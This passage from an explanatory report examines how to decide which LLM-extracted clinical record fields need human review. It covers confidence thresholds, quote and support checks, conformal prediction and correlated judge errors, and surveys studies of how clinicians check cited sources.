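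The threshold for review can differ between fields. If preventing a wrong entry for pulmonary embolism is worth 200 checks, that field is worth reviewing whenever its chance of error is above 0.5%. If preventing a wrong smoking status is worth only four checks, the threshold is 25%.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 100 of the 1,000 fields in the earlier example, which contain 50 errors. If the 100 flagged fields contain 30 errors and the reviewer corrects them all, 20 errors remain in the other 900 fields, a rate of 2.2%. If the flags are no better than chance, the flagged fields contain about 5 errors and about 45 remain in the other 900, the same 5% rate as before.

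If missing an error is as bad as doing 20 checks, a field is worth checking when its chance of error is above 5%. The useful flags then identify the right fields to check, because flagged fields have a 30% chance of error and the rest have a 2.2% chance. With the useless flags, every field has a 5% chance, so there is no reason to check one rather than another. If missing an error is as bad as doing 100 checks, the threshold falls to 1%, and all 1,000 fields are worth checking with either set of flags.

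### Setting a threshold on local notes

A builder can set the threshold in six steps:

1. Have someone fill in every field for a random sample of local notes, without seeing the model's output.
2. Run the system on the same notes and sort its judgements by confidence.
3. For each possible threshold, plot the error rate among the judgements above it against coverage, meaning here the share of fields the system would accept without review.
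4. Choose a threshold on half of the notes and test it on the other half.
5. Send everything below the threshold to a reviewer, along with a random share of what passes.
6. Repeat all this after any change of model, prompt or note type.

The cost rule should use the error rate of the fields just above the threshold, because the average over all accepted fields can be low even when the least certain ones still need checking.

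*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta et al., 2026) simulated this kind of review on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of treatment, GPT-5-mini decided whether the patient had started a new line of therapy and rated from 0 to 10 how likely a clinician was to agree. It got 56 of 780 decisions wrong. The researchers measured how many patients a clinician would have to review before the share of patients with an uncorrected error fell to 5%.

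| Which patients the clinician reviews first | Share reviewed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| Random order | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-rated confidence | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' earlier decisions | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (the ideal) | 29.8% |

Self-ratings saved reviewers a good deal of work in this study, even though 96% of the ratings were 8 or higher. But part of the saving came from differences in how many treatment changes patients had. Oni and colleagues multiplied the ratings for all of a patient's treatment changes, so patients with many changes got low scores, and their records also had more chances to contain an error. Sorting patients by the number of changes might have saved nearly as much work.

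The best practical method did not use self-ratings. It grouped similar treatment changes and estimated the chance of error from how often clinicians had overturned the model in that group:

*p* = (*e* + 4*π*) / (*n* + 4)

Here *n* is the number of the model's decisions in the group that clinicians have checked, *e* is the number they overturned, and *π* is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. If clinicians have overturned 3 of 10 decisions and *π* is 0.2, the estimate is 3.8/14, or 27%. This worked because the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of decision. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions and 34% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% and 5.4%.

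The type of field is useful for choosing what to review, even before the model is asked to rate its confidence. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026), reviewers rejected 253 of 7,326 extracted values, and errors depended mainly on how much reasoning about time a field required, such as building a treatment timeline or choosing the right event for a date.

Oni and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could see when the error rate reached 5%, but a real team has to estimate it. Clinicians would have had to review 84% of the patients using estimates based on self-ratings, compared with 56% using estimates based on earlier decisions. All the simulations also drew on the same 136 patients, so the savings could be quite different elsewhere.

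The random audit in step 5 directly estimates the error rate among accepted fields, but it has to be large enough. If 20 of 900 accepted fields are wrong, an audit of 100 has about a one in ten chance of missing them all. Finding no errors in 300 independent fields would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

Fields from the same document are not independent. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that errors on receipts and forms clustered so much that a sample of fields gave only about as much information as an independent sample half its size. An audit should therefore take a few fields from many notes rather than many fields from a few.

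Tied ratings cause another problem, since a threshold has to accept or reject all fields with the same rating. In one of Gurram's runs, a fault set one signal to zero and left many fields with identical scores. The smallest group a threshold could accept held 245 fields and had an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold could meet a 10% target. Self-ratings are prone to ties because models use few distinct numbers.

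Published error-coverage figures also need an arithmetic check. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that a system for reading business documents was right on 73.3% of fields overall and on 99.1% of the 80% in which it was most confident. These figures cannot describe the same set of fields, because even if every right answer were in that 80%, accuracy there would be only 91.6% (73.3/80).

### Combining the quote check, support check and rating

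The simplest way to combine the signals is to review a field if any of them gives a warning. Suppose the 100 flagged fields in the worked example came about like this:

| Result | Fields | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote check failed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Quote real, support check failed | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| Both checks passed, low confidence | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| No warning | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

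A builder can measure these rates on the labelled sample and apply the cost rule to each row. At a 5% threshold, the first three rows go to review. At a 25% threshold, fields whose only warning is low confidence do not go to review.

Fields that fail a check should go to a person, because deleting them would lose correct values. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) extracted 133 items from each of a set of prostate cancer trial papers. Two model agents read each paper in different ways, and a verifier reread the cited page. When the researchers tried removing every value the verifier could not reproduce, 53% of the removed values were correct.

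The main version of EviSearch queued values for review when the agents disagreed on them or the verifier could not reproduce them. The queue held 15.6% of the table's cells and 40% of its errors. Correcting all the errors in the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise it to 93.0%. The other 60% of the errors had raised no warning. Also reviewing every cell that both agents had left empty would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but would bring the share of cells reviewed to 63.4%. By my calculation, choosing the same number of additional cells at random would have done almost as well.

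Combining three signals helps much less if they miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 40% of the 50 errors in the worked example. If they catch errors independently, all three miss a given error with probability 0.6³, or 22%, so about 11 errors go undetected. If all three catch the same 20 errors, 30 go undetected.

A quote of only "type 2 diabetes" from the invented note, for instance, passes both checks if the judge reads nothing else, and nothing would lead a model that missed the word "Mother" to give a low rating. In Hooman and colleagues' system for finding signs of bowel cancer, automatic checking and correction left 1.5% of 4,033 judgements (about 60) unresolved, and these went to a person. The reported precision and recall imply that nearly 300 of the final judgements were wrong, so most of the errors never reached a person.

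Adding more judge models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth, with average correlation *ρ*, is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, so a judge from a different developer is the better choice. Even that may not be enough, since language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model.

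*Beyond human gold standards* found that requiring more models to agree raised accuracy on research abstracts to nearly 100%, but fewer abstracts received an agreed answer. *From API to Action*, a comparison of models on clinical trial data, still recommends human review to catch the rare error that all models share. The random audit in step 5 is the part of the procedure that can find such errors.

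With enough labelled data, a builder can instead train a small statistical model to combine the signals into one score. Gurram combined the extraction model's self-rating, agreement across three runs, two measures of whether the value appeared in the document, and a test of whether the text there supported it. On 800 receipts, Claude Sonnet 5 got 49% of fields right according to automatic labels. When the combined score was used with a target of 10% error, 32% of fields were accepted, with an error rate of 9.6%. Three people checked 149 accepted fields and found 2 wrong. Their error rate was lower partly because the automatic labels had marked some correct answers as errors.

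Results still depended on the quality of the self-ratings. Their AUROC was 0.845 for Sonnet 5 but 0.610 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and with Haiku the system could accept only about 17% of fields. Fitting the score and choosing the threshold on the same documents led to an actual error rate of 12.7%, against a target of 10%. A simpler score with five weights came much closer to the target, at 10.5%.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

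Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to compute a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In its usual form, the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies this form to medical questions. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used conformal prediction to decide which extractions to accept and which to send for review.

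The method starts with a set of extractions known to be right, called the calibration set. Each gets a score that is high when the model's confidence *p* was low:

*s* = −log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Code sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. To keep a share 1 − *α* of correct extractions, it sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 extractions and *α* = 0.1, that is the 90th score. The system then accepts new extractions that score at or below the threshold and sends the rest to a person.

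If the next correct extraction comes from the same kind of document as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because only the order of the scores matters.

Shrestha and Kim tested the method on 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the labels, which follow a standard format, and a judge model rated 97.7% of its extractions correct. On the X-ray reports, which are terse and full of hedged findings, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were both overconfident. The method adjusted its thresholds and came close to the 90% target on both kinds of document, rejecting about 9% to 13% of extractions.

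"Coverage" here means the share of correct extractions that the system keeps, not the share of all fields it accepts. On the drug labels, the system kept 88.5% to 90.8% of correct extractions and rejected the remaining 9.2% to 11.5%. The rejection rate is not a separate achievement, because a method that aims to keep 90% of correct extractions will reject about 10% of them by design.

The confidence scores came from the probabilities of the output words rather than from self-ratings, and many hosted models do not provide those probabilities. The same method could use self-ratings, but the threshold would be coarse because it could not separate outputs with the same rating.

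The guarantee does not limit errors among the accepted extractions. In the worked example, the system would keep about 855 of the 950 right judgements. If the confidence scores were unrelated to whether a judgement was right, it would also keep about 45 of the 50 wrong ones, so 5% of the 900 accepted judgements would still be wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on only 30.5% of the X-ray findings it labelled uncertain. Even if all of the 13.4% that the system rejected were wrong, only about 35% of the accepted ones would be right. The guarantee also does not cover findings that the model missed or documents unlike those in the calibration set.

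A revised version of the paper instead limits the error rate among accepted extractions, which is much harder. To keep the error rate below 10% on the X-ray reports, the system had to reject 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 19.6% of Llama's. Neither model could meet a 5% limit.

In Gurram's tests, stricter methods also left more fields for a person to review. His combined score met its 10% target on average but exceeded it in nearly half of the repeated tests. A stricter method designed to exceed the target at most a tenth of the time accepted 17% of fields, and one that also allowed for errors clustering within documents accepted 6%. *CARE* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to flag sentences in medical summaries, also found that long inputs still needed substantial review.

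### Training the model instead of only prompting it

A team that can train its own model may be able to reduce errors before review. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* trained Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to find listed features in notes that medical students wrote during a licensing exam. When prompted with a few worked examples, the model returned 3,081 hallucinated features and missed 6,376. After training on 700 annotated notes, it returned 311 hallucinated features and missed 708.

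Training had two phases. The first taught the model from notes paired with the right answers, and the second penalised it for confident wrong extractions and for missed features. Most of the improvement probably came from the first phase, since that phase alone, with only 100 notes, cut hallucinated features to 465.

All versions used the same code to check extractions against the note, but this check did not prevent every error. For example, the trained model cited "tylenol did not help" as evidence that an asthma inhaler had given no relief.

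Calibration got worse as the model improved. During the second phase of training on 100 notes, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.060 to 0.147, while the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. The model became underconfident because its average confidence, which came from word probabilities, stayed at 0.84 while its match with the annotations rose from 0.819 to 0.986.

A simple calculation shows how both changes can happen. If a model is right 98.6% of the time and always gives a confidence of 84%, then:

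ECE = 0.986 − 0.84 = 0.146

Brier score = 0.986 × 0.16² + 0.014 × 0.84² ≈ 0.035

These are almost exactly the reported final values. The ECE is high because the confidence is 15 points too low, and the Brier score is low because there are few errors. The trained model is the better choice for a builder, since labelled data can correct confidence that is uniformly too low. But the close match also suggests that the confidence scores did little to distinguish wrong extractions from correct ones.

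The exam notes cover only ten cases, and the model was tested on the same cases it was trained on. The prompted baseline was a small model, so the study does not show that training beats prompting a much stronger model.

### Separate confidence for the value and its evidence

A reviewer can't tell from a single score whether to doubt the value or the evidence for it. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) scores each separately for business documents. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, and a small open model marks where on the page each one came from. An even smaller network then estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the marked place is right. It bases these estimates on the open model's internal states and on whether the marked text matches the value.

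The extracted value and the evidence marked for it can be wrong separately. Before Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the open model for this task, it marked the wrong place for 58% of fields, but the extracted value was right in about half of those cases. With separate scores, a reviewer could glance at the marked text when only the value is in doubt, and search the page when only the evidence is. For clinical notes in plain text, a quote check already handles part of this review by finding the exact quoted words.

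On document types that the system had trained on, the AUROC was 0.940 for the value and 0.867 for the evidence. Accepting only fields with a value confidence of at least 0.90 gave 94.5% accuracy and kept 45% of fields. The same threshold was less reliable on an unfamiliar type, notices about large shareholdings, where it gave 81.9% accuracy and kept 34% of fields. Accepting every field in those notices would have given 77.2% accuracy.

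Labelling about 120 fields from each new document type restored much of the evidence confidence score's ability to rank errors. Its AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on a set of registration forms. The AUROC of value confidence rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the forms. A builder who adjusts a confidence score to local notes should therefore set aside some labelled notes to check that the new score ranks errors better than the old one.

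## How clinicians use quotes and confidence ratings

The cost rule for review assumes that a reviewer corrects every error in the fields they check. In practice, reviewers skip some checks and overlook some errors when they do check:

errors caught = errors present × share of them checked × share noticed when checked

A quote beside the model's judgement could lead clinicians to check it more often or less often, and Zhang and colleagues give arguments for both. Clinicians may not have time to search a cited document, so a short passage could make checking quick enough that they do it. But readers also tend to treat a citation as proof, and may then not check at all. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes.

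Researchers can determine whether quotes and confidence ratings help clinicians only by counting the errors that clinicians catch. Most experiments instead measure clinicians' trust, and more trust is an improvement only if the answers they trust are correct.

### Citations that few people check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got links to web pages related to the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

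Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see a web address. If readers check a tenth of answers without regard to which are wrong, they can catch at most a tenth of the errors.

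Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that doubt led people to check. If so, the checked answers may have been worse than a random tenth of the answers. The researchers did not record which answers were wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether checking caught any errors.

An earlier study, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), found the same habit among people with research training. Its 21 participants, who held or were studying for a doctorate, thought aloud while using AI search tools. One admitted to noticing a source and not verifying it. Yet all 21 found citations that did not support the text when they examined answers in their own field. Fourteen complained that checking was extra work, and one objected that the tools never showed which part of a source they had used. Pew Research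 Center studied records of everyday browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people very rarely clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries.

These tools gave readers links, whereas a quote is meant to save them from having to follow one. The results are therefore good evidence that a citation can reassure people who don't open it, but weaker evidence about how people respond to a quote printed next to the answer.

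### Clinicians with the source text in front of them

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) tested source previews with 30 urologists. The researchers built UroBot, a chatbot that retrieves passages from guidelines and shows a preview of the text behind each reference. The urologists compared it with ChatGPT over ten rounds of urological cancer cases.

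| Urologists' assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources properly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust, but its answers were better as well as easier to trace, so the previews may not be the reason. The comparison also does not show how much they trusted UroBot in the 27% of cases where its recommendation was incorrect, which is when trust does harm. A fairer test of the previews would present the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without the source text.

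*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, provides the best evidence on time spent. Scout is a tool at Duke University's hospitals that searches a patient's record and links each claim it makes to its source. For claims from notes, it also shows the relevant passage. Twenty staff from seven specialties each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order, and were told to verify Scout's work. Senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

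| Outcome | Record alone | Scout | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 38% less (31% to 44%) |
| Perceived workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Accuracy (0–10) | | | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness (0–10) | | | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |

With Scout, the staff saved more than three and a half minutes per case, even counting any checking they did, and their work was about as accurate and more complete. Nothing suggested that Scout made them overconfident. They rated their own performance slightly lower with it, by 4.8 points out of 100, although the physicians' scores were at least as good.

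However, the trial did not test a version of Scout without citations, which might have saved as much time by searching long records faster than staff could by hand. Gao and colleagues also scored only the finished work, so if Scout made few errors, staff could have scored well while checking almost nothing.

### Reports from hospitals

Hospitals have begun to publish figures from tools in daily use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study by Bodanki and colleagues of an assistant built into the patient record system at Mount Sinai in New York. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 97% of facts in a small validation set, so the true rate is probably close to this figure.

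In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the tool's summaries with little verification. That seems alarmingly high for summaries with seven flagged facts each, although Yesil Science presents it as scepticism because more than half were not comfortable. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, and Yesil Science does not report whether the tool showed its sources. The tool also used only 5.8% of the available notes on average, and quotes would not have shown what it left out.

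*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three months of Stanford's ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. The tool did not yet have automatic citations, though some users had expected them. A training video stressed the need to verify the output, but clinicians had to find the relevant passage in the record themselves. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and recommend tracking how often they open source documents. The team plans to add links from each fact to its exact place in the record, and warnings on highly uncertain outputs. Logging what users open before and after each change could provide some of the missing evidence on how clinicians use such features.

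*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes an assistant that Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel built for a Brussels hospital. The assistant lists the documents behind every answer, and users can open them inside the record system. More than a thousand people used it over five months.

| Tool | Sources shown | Claims that a checking model flagged | Positive share of user ratings |
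|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, Stanford | none yet | 2.33 per summary | about two thirds |
| Scout, Duke | link for each claim, with the passage if from a note | 0.73 per output | 62.5% |
| Brussels assistant | list of documents | not measured | 47% |

Scout's lower error count does not show that citations prevent errors, because the two hospitals tested different tasks and used different checking models. Duke's figure comes from 70 prepared tasks, and Stanford's comes from whatever summaries clinicians requested. Both counts are probably too high. Gao and colleagues reviewed five of Scout's outputs by hand and found support in the record for 11 of the 17 flagged claims. If the same proportion held at Stanford, its count would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8 errors per summary.

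Of the six claims in the Duke sample that really were unsupported, at least one relied on old information that a more recent note contradicted. Opening the source would not reveal the contradiction, as with the ten-year-old smoking history.

The reports on Scout and the Brussels assistant give no figures for how often users opened the sources. User ratings are a poor substitute, because users rated only 4.2% of Scout's interactions and under 1% of the Brussels assistant's replies, and a positive rating doesn't mean that an answer was free of errors. In the Brussels pilot, one doctor gave a thumbs-up to a reply while commenting that it had misreported an eye operation. Another flagged a hallucination that happened to be true. The assistant had written that the team was considering palliative care, which nobody had yet recorded. That doctor evidently knew the patient as well as the notes. Someone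 filling in a registry from old records would have only the notes, and would need to search them to find the problem.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. The senior doctors who read the summaries next caught mistakes the residents had left in, and they flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. Automation bias may explain this, if polished text made the residents less careful, but the AI drafts may also have started with more errors. Telling which would require a count of errors before editing.

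The other report is more reassuring. For ten weeks, Stanford emailed AI-written drafts to 11 senior hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the researchers concluded that such drafts may carry minimal safety risk. But the safety outcomes relied on doctors' own reports, which would leave out any errors they didn't notice.

### Showing the confidence rating to the reviewer

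None of these studies measured how seeing a confidence rating affects clinicians' decisions. A calculation based on the earlier example of 1,000 fields with 50 errors can still show when displaying a rating would help.

Suppose a reviewer with no ratings checks half the fields at random and notices every error in them. They catch 25 errors in 500 checks. With the ratings on screen, they check all 100 of the lowest-rated fields, but feel reassured about the other 900 and check only a fifth of those. That makes 280 checks. If *e* of the errors are in the 100 lowest-rated fields, the reviewer catches:

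*e* + 0.2 × (50 − *e*) = 10 + 0.8*e*

With the useful ratings from the earlier example, *e* is 30, and the reviewer catches 34 errors with little more than half the work. With ratings no better than chance, *e* is about 5, and the reviewer catches only 14. At least 19 of the 50 errors must be in the lowest-rated tenth for this reviewer to catch more errors than they would without ratings.

The useless ratings did harm by reassuring the reviewer, who made 280 checks instead of 500. They did not lead the reviewer to worse fields, since 280 random checks would also have caught 14 errors. A builder can avoid the false reassurance by using the rating to decide which fields go to a person and then hiding it from that person. Hiding it matters most in the random audit, where every field has passed the threshold and a reviewer who sees "98" beside each one may only skim them. The drawback is that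 a low number might have prompted a closer look.

### Which readers benefit

When people looked something up and had no duty to check it, citations made them more trusting, but they rarely looked at the sources. A clinician who glances at a summary between patients may behave similarly, although the evidence from hospitals is limited.

For staff whose task is to produce an accurate record, the Scout trial moderately supports the view that sources make checking quick enough that people do it. Seven of its 20 participants were nurses or other specialised staff, such as transplant coordinators and clinical researchers, whose work resembles filling in a registry. About a sixth of the queries in Duke's wider pilot also concerned registries and forms. But the trial covered only ten cases per person, and Shah and colleagues worry about what happens after months of mostly correct output.

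A team can test whether quotes help its own reviewers by planting errors in the model's output for old notes, showing quotes for one group of fields but not for another, and recording how many errors the reviewers catch and how long they take. If reviewers catch 60% of errors without quotes and 75% with them, the test needs about 150 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if there are only a few reviewers. Some planted errors should have genuine but misleading quotes, such as "type 2 diabetes" from the sentence about the patient's mother. If every planted error had an invented quote, the test would overstate how useful quotes are, because code can already catch invented quotes.
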